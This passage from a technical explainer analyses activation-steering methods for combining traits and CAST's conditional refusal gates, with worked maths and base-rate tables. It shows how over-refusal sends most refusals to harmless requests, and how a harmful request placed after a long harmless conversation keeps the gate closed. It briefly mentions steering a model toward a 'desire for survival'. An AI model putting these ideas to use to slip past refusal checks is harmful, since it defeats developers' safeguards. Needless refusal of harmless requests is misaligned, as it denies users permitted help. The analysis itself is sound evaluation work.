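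If one gate is closed, the rotation can even weaken a trait that needed no steering. Suppose the activation is (-1, 2, 3), with projections of -1 for concise and 2.2 for expert. Only the concise gate opens, so rotating the whole first part toward concise gives (2.24, 0, 3) and lowers the expert projection to -1.3. The paper's description allows the subspace to shrink to the plane of the one active trait, which would avoid much of this loss, but its pseudocode always uses the full joint subspace.

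The boost is less novel than the rotation because it is ordinary vector addition with a strength that depends on the gate. It projects each trait's difference in means onto the trait's plane, but that difference is already the plane's first axis, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

### How much better is ORBIT than addition?

The researchers tested the method on two Llama models and a Qwen model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The five conversational tones come from ToneBank, a benchmark by another group, and the personality traits come from TraitFactory, which the researchers created. The table compares ORBIT's average gain in trait score (on a scale from 0 to 10) with the gains for addition from the previous section.

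| Vectors | Tones, addition | Tones, ORBIT | Personality, addition | Personality, ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.22 | 2.51 | 1.22 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.12 | 0.45 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 1.73 |

ORBIT's advantage is large for personality traits and grows with the number of vectors, but it is modest for tones and almost disappears when three are combined. Coherence was similar for the two methods. A judge from a different model family ranked them in the same order on pairs and triples of personality traits in Qwen. ORBIT's average geometric gain was positive in all 18 combinations of model, benchmark and number of vectors.

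*ORBIT* suggests that rotation works better than addition because it keeps the activation's length stable and can therefore act at every layer, while the paper applied addition at only one. This explanation is more convincing than the removal of conflicts, because ORBIT also beats addition on a single personality trait, where there is nothing to conflict with. If removing conflicts were the main benefit, one would also expect the biggest gains on tones, which include the opposing concise and expert vectors, since most of the personality vectors overlap little.

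The boost also contributes a lot. In a test on pairs of personality traits in Qwen, the average score was 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the standard boost added. The unsteered score in the main experiment was 1.66, so the boost accounts for more than half of the gain. Doubling the boost raised the score to 4.12 but reduced coherence from 82 to 57, so loss of coherence still limits how strongly the model can be steered.

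To test whether the joint subspace itself helps, the researchers compared ORBIT with simpler ways of combining single-trait rotations. They applied the rotations one after another, or computed them separately and added or averaged the changes. For each trait, the table shows the unsteered score, the highest score among these simpler methods, and ORBIT's score.

| Pair | Trait | Unsteered | Best simple rotation | ORBIT |
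|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy and sycophancy | Empathy | 6.75 | 7.56 | 8.75 |
| | Sycophancy | 1.94 | 2.00 | 3.44 |
| Concise and expert | Concise | 5.75 | 6.13 | 6.38 |
| | Expert | 7.50 | 7.69 | 7.69 |

The joint method is clearly better on empathy and sycophancy. On concise and expert, the pair that conflicts more, it improves the score by at most a quarter of a point. If this test used the boost with the joint method, the boost may explain part of the difference.

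It works much better when the developer wants to raise one trait and lower another. In the smaller Llama model, steering toward casual and away from expert raised the casual score from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowered the expert score from 7.31 to 1.41. Coherence fell from 95 to 84. Steering toward either goal probably helps with the other, because casual writing tends to sound less expert.

ORBIT also outperformed addition with four and five tones, scoring 5.16 and 4.90. But like addition's scores, these may be no better than the scores without steering.

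### Using a classifier's gradient

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduces K-Steering, which computes a new direction from each activation instead of starting from fixed vectors, as the methods so far do. K-Steering trains a small neural network to recognize several tones or debating styles from the model's activations. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and gives one score per style.

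To steer, K-Steering computes a loss L, which is the average score of the unwanted styles minus the average score of the wanted ones. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the method moves the activation a the other way:

a′ = a − α∇L

Because K-Steering's classifier is nonlinear, the steering direction can differ between activations. For example, a formal answer and a casual one might need different changes to sound more expert. If the classifier were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere and K-Steering would just add a fixed vector.

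Yet a single step still averages the traits' directions, because the gradient of the average of two scores is the average of their gradients. Two opposing gradients therefore partly cancel, just as fixed vectors do. Taking several smaller steps can help because the method recomputes the gradient after each one.

Oozeer and colleagues compared one-step K-Steering with averaged difference-in-means vectors on two benchmarks they created, ToneBank (six tones) and DebateMix (ten debating styles). They used three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. A separate classifier, trained on final-layer activations, measured how much steering raised the probability of each target style. The figures below are averages over five pairings of model and benchmark.

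| Target styles | Averaged vectors | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

K-Steering scores higher at each number of styles, although averaged vectors did better on pairs of tones in Mistral, scoring 0.12 to K-Steering's 0.09. Scores decline down the table partly because the classifier's probabilities sum to 1, which limits the average probability of three target styles to 0.33.

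A bigger concern is that the classifier used to measure success had the same design as the one used to steer the model. The researchers therefore asked a language model to judge the written answers in 15 cases where the classifier measured the largest differences between the two methods. The judge agreed with the classifier in 10 of them. In the five cases with three target styles, it agreed in only two and preferred the averaged vectors in the other three.

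When the researchers applied each method at every layer, neither was clearly better. They tested six combinations of a style to increase and a style to avoid, and both methods often scored about 0.8 on a scale that included coherence. This is further evidence that steering at more layers can matter as much as how the direction is computed.

### Steering toward a learned boundary

*Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) also uses gradients but combines traits differently. It trains a small network f for each trait, whose score is positive when the activation shows the trait and negative when it doesn't. The boundary is where f equals 0, and the gradient of f gives the local direction toward the trait's side. The network works in a space shared by several layers, which should make steering consistent across them.

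For two traits, a natural goal is to raise the lower of the two scores. The minimum has no well-defined gradient when the scores are equal, so Li and colleagues use a smooth approximation:

g = −τ log(e^(−f₁/τ) + e^(−f₂/τ))

Here τ controls how closely g follows the minimum. The gradient of g is a weighted average of the two traits' gradients, with weights proportional to e^(−f₁/τ) and e^(−f₂/τ). If f₁ = 1, f₂ = −1 and τ = 1, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the missing trait gets most of the weight. The two gradients may still oppose each other, but the average always favors the trait with the lower score at that moment.

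On multiple-choice questions from an existing dataset, they steered Llama 2 Chat toward an interest in science, a desire for survival and short-term thinking at once. The method averaged 78.4%, well above plain addition at 69.8% but barely above the best trained alternative at 78.0%. The formula is meant to balance the traits, and the new method's weakest trait scored 72.0%, compared with only 57.8% for that alternative.

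Steer2Adapt, by Han and colleagues, searches over the strengths of its basis vectors and leaves the vectors themselves unchanged. Each trial runs the model with the whole combination, so the task score reflects any interference between vectors that affects performance on the task. The search can therefore find strengths that compensate for overlap without measuring the overlap. It can't help if no mixture of the basis vectors produces the needed direction, and it has to be repeated for each new task.

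### Training-free or trained?

Methods that need no training are easier to extend. The table shows what each method requires when a developer adds a trait or combines existing traits in a new way.

| Method | New trait | New combination |
|---|---|---|
| Ogasawara and colleagues | New vector and clipping interval | Recompute a small matrix |
| *ORBIT* | New plane from up to 150 pairs of examples | Rebuild the subspace, tune the boost if used |
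| Oozeer and colleagues | Retrain the classifier | Tune the strength |
| Li and colleagues | Train a new scoring network | Combine the existing scores |
| Steer2Adapt | New basis vector | New search, if the task changes |

The difference matters most for products that let users invent their own traits. For a fixed list of tones, training a classifier once takes little work, and K-Steering can then combine any of them without retraining. However, K-Steering must compute gradients through the classifier while the model generates text, whereas ORBIT needs only projections and other simple matrix operations.

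Trained methods could in principle learn interactions that fixed vectors miss, but the evidence that they control combinations better is weak. *ORBIT* compares its method with two trained ones on HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, asking for helpful, coherent and concise answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, both trained methods lowered helpfulness by at least 0.2. ORBIT, without its boost, left helpfulness almost unchanged and reduced wordiness from 2.71 to 2.50. The effect is modest, but the researchers didn't design this benchmark for their own method.

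The direct comparisons with K-Steering are harder to interpret. Oozeer and colleagues found that K-Steering beat averaged vectors on ToneBank in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In the *ORBIT* tests on the same benchmark and model, it did worse than plain addition and, with two or three tones, slightly worse than no steering. The two studies measured success differently, and the later one used a weaker classifier, with 128 hidden units instead of 256 and 5 rounds of training instead of 30. These differences could explain at least part of the reversal. Both K-Steering and ORBIT also score low in an independent comparison covered in a later section, so neither method's reported lead is secure.

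## How does a condition vector decide when to steer?

Selective refusal requires a condition for steering because adding a refusal vector to every prompt makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, measured this effect in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models refused at most 1% of harmless requests without steering and at least 97% with it.

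*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which adds a check that decides whether to steer. CAST uses two vectors. The behavior vector v is an ordinary steering vector, which in this case makes the model refuse. The condition vector c represents a class of prompts, such as harmful requests. CAST compares the activations with c but never adds c to them.

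### The procedure, step by step

Steps 1 to 6 happen once, before anyone uses the model. Steps 7 and 8 happen for each prompt.

1. Collect contrasting examples of the behavior. Lee and colleagues took 100 harmless instructions and attached either a typical opening of a refusal, such as "Sorry I can't", or a typical opening of a helpful answer. With 100 openings of each kind, this makes 10,000 pairs.
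2. Collect contrasting examples of the condition. These are prompts inside and outside the target class, with no answers attached.
3. Run the model on all the examples and average the activations at each layer. For the behavior vector, average only over the tokens of the attached opening. For the condition vector, average over all tokens of the prompt.
4. Use principal component analysis to extract one behavior vector and one condition vector per layer.
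5. Search for the rule that best separates the two classes of prompts. A rule consists of a layer, a threshold θ and a comparison direction ("above" or "below").
6. Choose the layers and the strength α for the behavior vector by hand.
7. When a prompt arrives, the model first processes all of its tokens in one forward pass (one run through the layers). During this pass, compute the similarity between the activation and the condition vector at the chosen layer, and apply the rule.
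8. If the prompt meets the condition, add the behavior vector in every later pass, so that it affects each generated token. If not, leave the model alone.

The behavior vector and the condition vector need different tokens. Both examples in a behavior pair contain the same instruction, so only the response opening attached to it distinguishes refusing from helping. A condition such as "harmful" can depend on words anywhere in the prompt, so the condition vector uses an average over the whole prompt. Lee and colleagues warn that this averaging can also make the vector sensitive to the prompt's length.

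In step 4, the method subtracts the average activation and then applies principal component analysis, which doesn't use the labels "harmful" and "harmless". If the prompts differ more in topic or length than in harmfulness, the first component may represent topic or length. The details of the subtraction also seem to matter. Lee's code repository lists a correction to the subtraction in July 2025. A month later, a "pairwise" version became the default because its results are closer to the published ones.

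The search in step 5 is cheap because the model has to process each example only once. The program stores the similarities at all layers and then tries the rules on the stored numbers. The repository's example settings cover 13 layers, about 1,000 thresholds and two directions, or roughly 26,000 rules. The search keeps the rule with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of target prompts the rule flags, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of other prompts it flags. A perfect rule scores 1.

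The condition layer has to come before the behavior layers for the decision to take effect in the same pass. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3, the check for harmful requests happens at layer 7, and the refusal vectors are added at layers 15 and 17 to 24. By default, Lee's code adds the refusal vectors during the pass that processes the prompt and during later passes.

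### What the similarity measures

The formula for CAST is

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) αv

where proj_c h is the projection of the activation h onto the condition vector c, and sim is cosine similarity. The function f is a hard gate. It equals 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of θ and 0 otherwise.

It may seem odd to compare h with its own projection instead of with c. The projection is

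proj_c h = (h · c / ‖c‖²) c

Its dot product with h is (h · c)² / ‖c‖², and its norm is |h · c| / ‖c‖. The similarity is therefore

sim(h, proj_c h) = [(h · c)² / ‖c‖²] / [‖h‖ × |h · c| / ‖c‖] = |h · c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

This is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between h and c. For example, let c = (1, 0). The activation (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0), and the similarity between them is 9 / (5×3) = 0.6. The activation (-3, 4) has the projection (-3, 0) and gets the same score, even though it lies on the opposite side of the vertical axis.

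Ignoring the sign means the check gives the same result for c and −c, which helps because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. But CAST then cannot separate two classes that lie symmetrically on opposite sides of zero. If harmful prompts clustered around (-3, 4) and harmless ones around (3, 4), the ordinary cosine would separate them easily, while CAST would need a different layer.

In practice, Lee and colleagues use a slightly different score, sim(h, tanh(proj_c h)). The tanh function maps each entry of the projection to a value between -1 and 1. It barely changes small entries but shrinks large ones, so 0.5 becomes 0.46 and 3 becomes 0.995. They say only that this makes the behavior more predictable. A likely reason is that it stops a few very large entries from dominating the score. The toy example still gives 0.6 because its projection has only one nonzero entry.

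### Why "harmful" can mean a low similarity

Under the rule that the search found for Hermes 2 Pro, the model refuses when a prompt's similarity to the harmful condition vector at layer 7 is below 0.048. This is the opposite of what one would expect, which is that harmful prompts have a high similarity to that vector.

This can happen because the extraction subtracts the average activation but the check does not. Suppose harmful prompts have activations around (1, 4) and harmless prompts around (3, 4). The average is (2, 4), and subtracting it leaves (-1, 0) and (1, 0), so the condition vector is (1, 0) or (-1, 0). The check uses the original activations, so it gives harmful prompts a similarity of 1/√17 ≈ 0.24 and harmless prompts 3/5 = 0.6. The right rule is something like "refuse below 0.4", even though the condition vector captures the difference between the classes perfectly.

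The positions of the two classes relative to zero determine which one has the higher similarity, and these positions vary between models and layers. The table shows the rules the search found for harmful requests in seven models.

| Model | Condition layer | Refuse when the similarity is |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8 billion parameters) | 8 | above 0.031 |
| Qwen 1.5 (32 billion parameters) | 7 | above 0.139 |
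| Danube 3 | 15 | above 0.05 |
| Zephyr | 2 | above 0.558 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 7 | below 0.048 |
| OLMo | 8 | below 0.04 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 8 | below 0.065 |

Neither the direction nor the threshold carries over from one model to another. The direction can even differ between conditions in the same model. In Hermes 2 Pro, the rule for legal questions is "below" and the rule for health questions is "above". (Rules can also combine several conditions, which is the subject of the next section.)

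Most of these thresholds are close to zero, so the activations are almost orthogonal to the condition vector and the check relies on small differences. An online demonstration, *CAST*, by Lee, Padhi and colleagues, makes Hermes 2 Pro refuse legal questions and prints the similarity for eight prompts. Four ordinary prompts, such as a request for a story about a dog, scored between 0.039 and 0.042, above the threshold of 0.038. Four legal prompts scored below it, between 0.030 and 0.035. All eight scores correspond to angles between 87.6 and 88.3 degrees.

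The rule sorted all eight prompts correctly, but its F1 score in the search was only 0.829. If false positives and false negatives were equally common, the rule missed 17% of legal questions, and 17% of the prompts it flagged were not legal questions.

The demonstration also shows that a gate doesn't change what the behavior vector does. With the gate, the model answered the four ordinary prompts exactly as it did without steering, and the four legal prompts exactly as it did with ungated steering. Not all of the legal answers were clean refusals. In one, the model denied being an AI and offered information about the requested legal assistant before declining to give legal advice.

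### The harmful-request experiment

For their main test, Lee and colleagues needed a condition vector for harmful requests in general. They started from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests in 45 categories, and had a language model write 90 new prompts for each category. They paired each of these 4,050 prompts with a random harmless instruction from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday tasks. They then tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of prompts that three of the models refused.

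| Model | Prompts | No steering | Refusal vector on every prompt | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8 billion) | Harmful | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 |
| | Harmless | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| OLMo | Harmful | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 |
| | Harmless | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | Harmful | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 |
| | Harmless | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |

The gate keeps most of the refusals that steering adds on harmful prompts and removes nearly all of those it adds on harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 Chat 13B, which their developers trained to refuse harmful requests, refused 76.2% and 88.4% of the same harmful prompts and 2% to 3% of the harmless ones. This comparison is approximate because those developers may have used a different definition of harm.

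These refusal rates combine two things, how often the gate opens and how well the refusal vector works when it does. One can roughly separate them. Suppose the gate opens on a fraction t of harmful prompts, and that the prompts it misses are typical of the rest. For Hermes 2 Pro,

19.3 + t(98.0 − 19.3) = 83.3

which gives t ≈ 0.81. The same calculation gives about 0.83 for Qwen and 0.82 for OLMo. On harmless prompts, the gate opens about 1% to 2% of the time in all three models. Across six of the seven models, the estimate for harmful prompts stays between 76% and 83%. (The calculation breaks down for the largest Qwen model, which already refused 80.7% of harmful prompts without steering.) So the gates seem to miss about a fifth of harmful requests, and a stronger refusal vector would not help with those.

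In Danube 3, the refusal vector also limits the refusal rate. Adding it to every input made the model refuse only 77.1% of harmful prompts, so CAST's 69.8% is not far below what a perfect gate could have achieved.

The experiment probably makes detection look easier than it is. The paper's appendix describes writing variations of every harmful prompt in SORRY-Bench, so the "unseen" test prompts probably had close variants in the training data. The harmful and harmless prompts also come from different datasets, so a gate could partly learn to tell Alpaca's short everyday tasks from SORRY-Bench's style of request. A harder test would include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

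Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if a trained classifier labelled it one or if it contained any word or phrase from a list that includes "sorry", "harm", "illegal" and "consequences". A model that complies with a harmful request but warns about the consequences would therefore count as refusing. The same scoring applies to the unsteered models, so the improvement is real, but the absolute refusal rates for harmful prompts may be somewhat too high.

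Collecting more examples is unlikely to improve the gate much, because its performance leveled off quickly as Lee and colleagues added training prompts. They suggest that performance depends more on how clearly the model represents the condition and how well the examples capture it than on the number of examples.

### What happens when harmful requests are rare?

Nearly half of the prompts in the experiment were harmful. The share is far lower in most products, so with the same false refusal rate of 2.4%, harmless prompts would make up a larger share of the prompts refused.

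Suppose that Hermes 2 Pro with CAST receives 10,000 prompts and 1% of them are harmful. It refuses

harmful: 100 × 0.833 ≈ 83
harmless: 9,900 × 0.024 ≈ 238

So about three out of four refusals go to people who asked for something harmless. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
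|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,165 | 120 | 97% |
| 10% | 833 | 216 | 79% |
| 1% | 83 | 238 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 240 | 3% |

The unsteered model would make some of these mistakes even without CAST. When 1% of prompts are harmful, it would refuse 19 harmful prompts and 99 harmless ones, so CAST adds 64 correct refusals and 139 wrong ones. Applying the refusal vector to every prompt would make the model refuse 98 harmful prompts and almost 9,100 harmless ones.

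The figure of 238 is also a rough estimate, because the 2.4% rate behind it comes from only 12 refusals on 500 harmless test prompts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.1%, which would mean roughly 140 to 410 wrong refusals.

The same problem affects the choice of threshold. The search maximizes F1 on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so missing a harmful prompt counts the same as wrongly flagging a harmless one. Treating Hermes 2 Pro's refusals as the gate's decisions gives an F1 score of 0.90 on balanced data but 0.40 when 1% of prompts are harmful. Among 10,000 prompts with that share, raising the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts by one percentage point catches one more harmful prompt and wrongly refuses 99 more harmless ones.

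A developer who expects few harmful prompts should therefore consider a stricter threshold. For a "below" rule like the one in Hermes 2 Pro, that means lowering θ. In an invented example, this reduces refusals to 60% of harmful prompts and 1.2% of harmless ones. If 1% of 10,000 prompts were harmful, the model would then refuse 60 harmful and 119 harmless prompts, so about a third of its refusals would be correct. Whether this is better depends on how bad it is to answer a harmful request. For instructions that could get someone killed, a developer might accept hundreds of wrong refusals to catch one more request.

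Lee and colleagues show that moving the threshold makes the model more or less strict, but they don't measure the trade-off in detail. With a fixed threshold, the model gets either the full refusal vector or none of it, even when a prompt is close to the threshold. A later section covers graded alternatives.

### What does a check on the prompt miss?

CAST checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. This saves computation, but nothing that happens afterward can affect the decision.

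The most direct gap is that the check does not cover the model's own output. If an innocent-looking prompt leads to harmful text, the refusal vector stays off while the model writes it. According to the paper's main text, the condition can also depend on generated text, but according to the appendix, the check happens only in the first full pass. Similarly, once the refusal vector is on, it stays on for the whole answer, even if the first few generated words show that the request was harmless.

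In a conversation with several turns, the outcome depends on how often the developer runs the check. If the program keeps its first decision, a user can get past the check by starting with a harmless question and asking for something harmful later. If the program rechecks the whole conversation at every turn, averaging over a long harmless history can hide a short harmful request.

The toy example shows how. Harmless tokens average (3, 4), harmful ones average (1, 4), and the model refuses when the similarity is below 0.4. After 900 tokens of harmless conversation, the user writes a harmful request of 100 tokens. The average over the conversation is

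0.9 × (3, 4) + 0.1 × (1, 4) = (2.8, 4)

Its similarity to c is 0.57, so the gate stays closed. The harmful part would have to make up about 63% of the conversation to open it. Checking only the newest message avoids this dilution, but that message may be harmful only in context, for example if it just asks for more detail on the previous answer.

Later turns can also show that a request was innocent. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of conversations in which the user first asks something that seems harmful and may then explain a benign purpose. It compares the model's first answer with its answers after clarification and with its answer to a single prompt that includes both the request and the purpose. If a CAST program kept its decision from the first turn, the explanation could not switch off the refusal vector. Lee and colleagues tested CAST on single prompts, so their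 results don't show how often any of these problems would occur.

### What the behavior vector does after the gate opens

The gate only controls whether the refusal vector is added. Cheng and colleagues traced the effect of such a vector through the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B to find out how it produces a refusal.

Each layer of these models has an attention part, which copies information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which processes each token separately. Cheng and colleagues treated the model as a network in which the output of each part feeds into all the later ones. They ran the model with and without the refusal vector and estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference in the next token. They did this across the whole answer, not only at its first word.

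When the researchers let the vector influence only 8% to 11% of the connections and held the rest at their unsteered values, they recovered about 85% of the effect. When they let it influence only the remaining connections, they recovered almost none.

They then blocked different parts of the vector's effect and measured whether the vector could still make the models refuse harmless prompts. Attention scores determine which tokens a part of the model draws information from, and attention values are the information itself. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that the steered models refused.

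| What the researchers blocked | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Changes to attention scores | 97 | 86 | 93 |
| Changes to attention values | 43 | 1 | 51 |
| The vector's direct effect on feed-forward parts | 71 | 47 | 38 |

The refusal vector works mainly by changing the information that attention passes on and by acting directly on the feed-forward layers. Its effect depends little on changing which tokens the model attends to.

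Part of this result follows from arithmetic. The scores that an attention head (a unit of the attention part) assigns to the tokens add up to 1. If every token carries the same steering vector s, a head that gives two tokens scores of 0.7 and 0.3 collects 0.7s + 0.3s = s, ignoring the rescaling before each layer. With scores of 0.2 and 0.8, it still collects s. The head then multiplies s by a fixed matrix, so the contribution from s has the same direction for every prompt.

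Cheng and colleagues identified the vocabulary words that these contributions promote most. In Gemma, one head consistently promoted words similar to "forbidden", and another promoted words such as "never" and "malignant" for one of the refusal vectors they tested. So the refusal vector has much the same prohibitive effect through these heads whether the user asks about explosives or the capital of France. This helps explain why ungated steering is so indiscriminate, and why CAST needs a separate vector to distinguish between prompts.

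Refusal vectors with quite different directions seem to work in similar ways. Cheng and colleagues also trained refusal vectors by optimization in Gemma and Llama. These had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other and with the difference-in-means vector, but they worked through largely the same connections, and the connections identified for one vector carried most of the effect of another. CAST's refusal vectors probably work in a similar way, although they come from principal component analysis, which the study did not test. The study also steered at a single layer, whereas CAST adds refusal vectors at nine layers of Hermes 2 Pro.

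## Can several conditions be combined into rules?

A developer can join several condition vectors into a rule such as "refuse if the prompt contains hate speech or a legal question". CAST supports OR, where one condition is enough, and NOT, which reverses a condition. Such rules work fairly well on prompts that clearly belong to one topic. But each added condition brings its own detection errors, and rules that call for opposite actions can weaken each other.

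### Joining conditions with OR

When two conditions are joined by OR, CAST's gate opens if either similarity falls on the chosen side of its threshold. The gate is either 0 or 1, so a prompt that meets both conditions gets the same refusal vector at the same strength as a prompt that meets only one.

Each condition keeps its own layer, threshold and direction. Lee and colleagues used these settings for five topics in Hermes 2 Pro:

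| Topic | Layer | Condition holds when the similarity is |
|---|---|---|
| Crime planning | 3 | below 0.024 |
| Legal opinion | 4 | below 0.021 |
| Health consultation | 4 | above 0.014 |
| Hate speech | 7 | above 0.029 |
| Sexual content | 7 | above 0.037 |

Suppose a prompt scores 0.025 on the legal vector at layer 4 and 0.033 on the hate speech vector at layer 7. The prompt fails the legal condition but meets the hate speech condition, so the model should refuse. All five checks happen before layer 15, where the refusal vectors are first applied, so the rule can run in one forward pass.

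These settings can vary for the same topic. In their online demonstration, Lee and colleagues check for legal questions in the same model at layer 7, with a threshold of 0.038.

### Five topics from the same prompts

To test such rules, Lee and colleagues took 1,300 everyday prompts from Alpaca and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to fit each of the five topics. "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist" for crime planning and "Write three aspects of copyright law" for legal opinion. With the originals, this gave six categories. They used 700 prompts per category for training and 500 for testing, and don't explain what happened to the other 100.

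For each topic's condition vector, the researchers used the 3,500 training prompts from the other five categories as negative examples. They repeated the topic's own 700 prompts five times to match that number.

The paraphrases had to keep the original's first word, sentence structure and approximate length, so a detector can't separate the topics by length or style. The test is better than the harmful-request experiment in that respect. But it is easier than real use, because the instructions to GPT-4o also banned the other four topics from each paraphrase. The test should therefore contain few prompts like "Can I sue my doctor?", which is about both law and health.

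The rules worked as intended. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, already refused many requests about crime and hate speech. Adding conditions for legal and health questions extended its refusals to those topics, and it still answered ordinary prompts. Subtracting the refusal vector instead of adding it removed refusals on a chosen topic.

### Confining a model to one domain

A developer can use NOT to limit an assistant to health questions without listing every topic it should refuse, since such a list would never be complete. The developer keeps the health detector and reverses its comparison, so the model refuses whenever the prompt does not look like a health question. In Hermes 2 Pro, that means refusing when the similarity at layer 4 is 0.014 or lower.

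Lee and colleagues tested these negated rules on four topics that were not used in training: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. The restriction still worked, because the detector only has to recognize the permitted topic. A new topic gets past the restriction only if its activations resemble those of the permitted one.

How closely the permitted topic resembles the others seems to affect how well the restriction works. The model refused other topics more reliably when it was confined to hate speech than when it was confined to legal opinions. The researchers measured how far each topic was from the others by computing sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a sentence's meaning, and averaging the cosine distances between topics. Restriction worked better for more distant topics. This pattern is plausible but not firmly established, because only five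 permitted topics were compared.

The measure of success was the increase in refusals outside the permitted topic. A model that refused everything would score highest on this measure, so a developer also needs to check how often the model still answers permitted questions.

### Would a written instruction do as well?

An alternative is to tell the model in its prompt to answer health questions and refuse everything else. Lee and colleagues tested this, and CAST restricted the model better than prompting did for most of the permitted topics. However, they plot the prompting result as a single average, and a more careful instruction or a newer model might do better, so the comparison doesn't settle whether steering is worth the extra effort today.

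Models seem to process a written rule in two stages, much as CAST does. *Test, then Route* (2026) studied simplified versions of instructions such as "if the request asks for medical advice, refuse; otherwise answer". The part of the computation that tests the condition worked similarly across languages and kinds of condition. The part that selects the action depended on the word used for the action, so an intervention built for "refuse" would not carry over to "decline". The study did not test rules that combine several conditions.

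Detectors that use little compute are bad at the general task of taking any written rule and flagging violations of it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested them on cases where the topic alone did not reveal the answer, and they did little or no better than chance. The best probe trained directly on such cases got all four judgments in a set right 11% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A language model that could reason step by step did so 74% of the time, though on only 40 sets. It is therefore probably better to use detectors to recognize topics and ordinary code to handle the logic.

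### How errors accumulate

Suppose five detectors each wrongly fire on 2% of harmless prompts. If a rule joins them with OR, any one of these false alarms causes a refusal. When the false alarms never coincide, the total is 5 × 2% = 10%. When they are independent, it is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

The total could be as low as 2% if all five detectors made exactly the same mistakes. Some of their mistakes probably do overlap, because the detectors read the same model's activations. The table shows how the total grows.

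| Detectors joined by OR | False alarms if independent | Highest possible | Rate per detector that guarantees at most 2% in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 4% | 1% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 40% | 0.1% |

A developer who tunes each detector separately and accepts 2% for each may therefore find that the finished rule does worse than expected. The way CAST sets thresholds could add to the problem. Only 700 of the 3,500 negative examples for each topic were everyday prompts, so the search was weighted more toward separating the topics from one another than from ordinary requests, which make up most of the traffic in many products.

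Combining detectors with OR does little to reduce missed detections. If the hate speech detector misses 20% of hate speech, the other four can catch some of it only through false alarms. If those false alarms are independent and each detector's rate is 2%, the share of hate speech that gets through falls from 20% to 0.20 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 18.4%.

Negating a rule's condition changes the effect of detection errors. If a legal assistant refuses every question that its detector doesn't classify as legal, a missed detection makes it refuse a legitimate question, and a false alarm makes it answer an off-topic one. The legal detector in the online demonstration missed an estimated 17% of legal questions. Under a rule that refuses legal questions, the model would answer those 17%, while under the negated rule it would refuse them.

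Suppose this assistant receives 1,000 prompts, 900 of them legal, and its detector wrongly fires on 2% of the rest. It refuses 153 of the 900 legal questions and answers 2 of the 100 off-topic ones. Most companies would want a looser threshold, so the setting that suits "refuse legal questions" shouldn't be reused for "answer only legal questions" without adjustment. The program could also refuse short messages such as "thanks" or "can you explain that more simply?" if it checks them without the earlier conversation.

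### When two rules demand opposite actions

Lee and colleagues also combined rules that add refusal for some topics with rules that remove it for others. This can completely change what a model refuses, but they found that it often made the added refusals less effective, because some conditions for removing refusal conflicted with the new conditions for adding it.

The settings for Llama 3.1 8B show how this could happen. To induce refusal, the program adds the refusal vector at layers 17 to 24 with a strength of 1.7. To suppress it, the program subtracts the vector at layers 14 to 28 with a strength of 1. If both rules fire on the same prompt and the program applies both, the net strengths are:

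| Layers | Inducing rule | Suppressing rule | Net strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| 17 to 24 | 1.7 | -1 | 0.7 |
| 25 to 28 | 0 | -1 | -1 |

The push toward refusal shrinks by more than half at eight layers, and at seven others the model is pushed away from refusing.

Each prompt in this experiment was supposed to contain only one topic, so the conflicts between rules probably came mostly from detectors firing on the wrong topic. Even with accurate detectors, a question about forging prescriptions could trigger both a rule that refuses crime planning and a rule that permits health questions.

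This problem differs from overlap between steering vectors. Concise and expert vectors partly cancel because of their directions, even when a user wants both. Here the two rules use the same vector with opposite signs, so orthogonalizing one against the other would leave nothing. The remedy is to decide which rule takes priority. For crime planning, giving priority to refusal seems clearly safer, because a false alarm then blocks a useful answer, whereas a false alarm when permission has priority can remove the refusal of a dangerous request.

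### Later systems with AND

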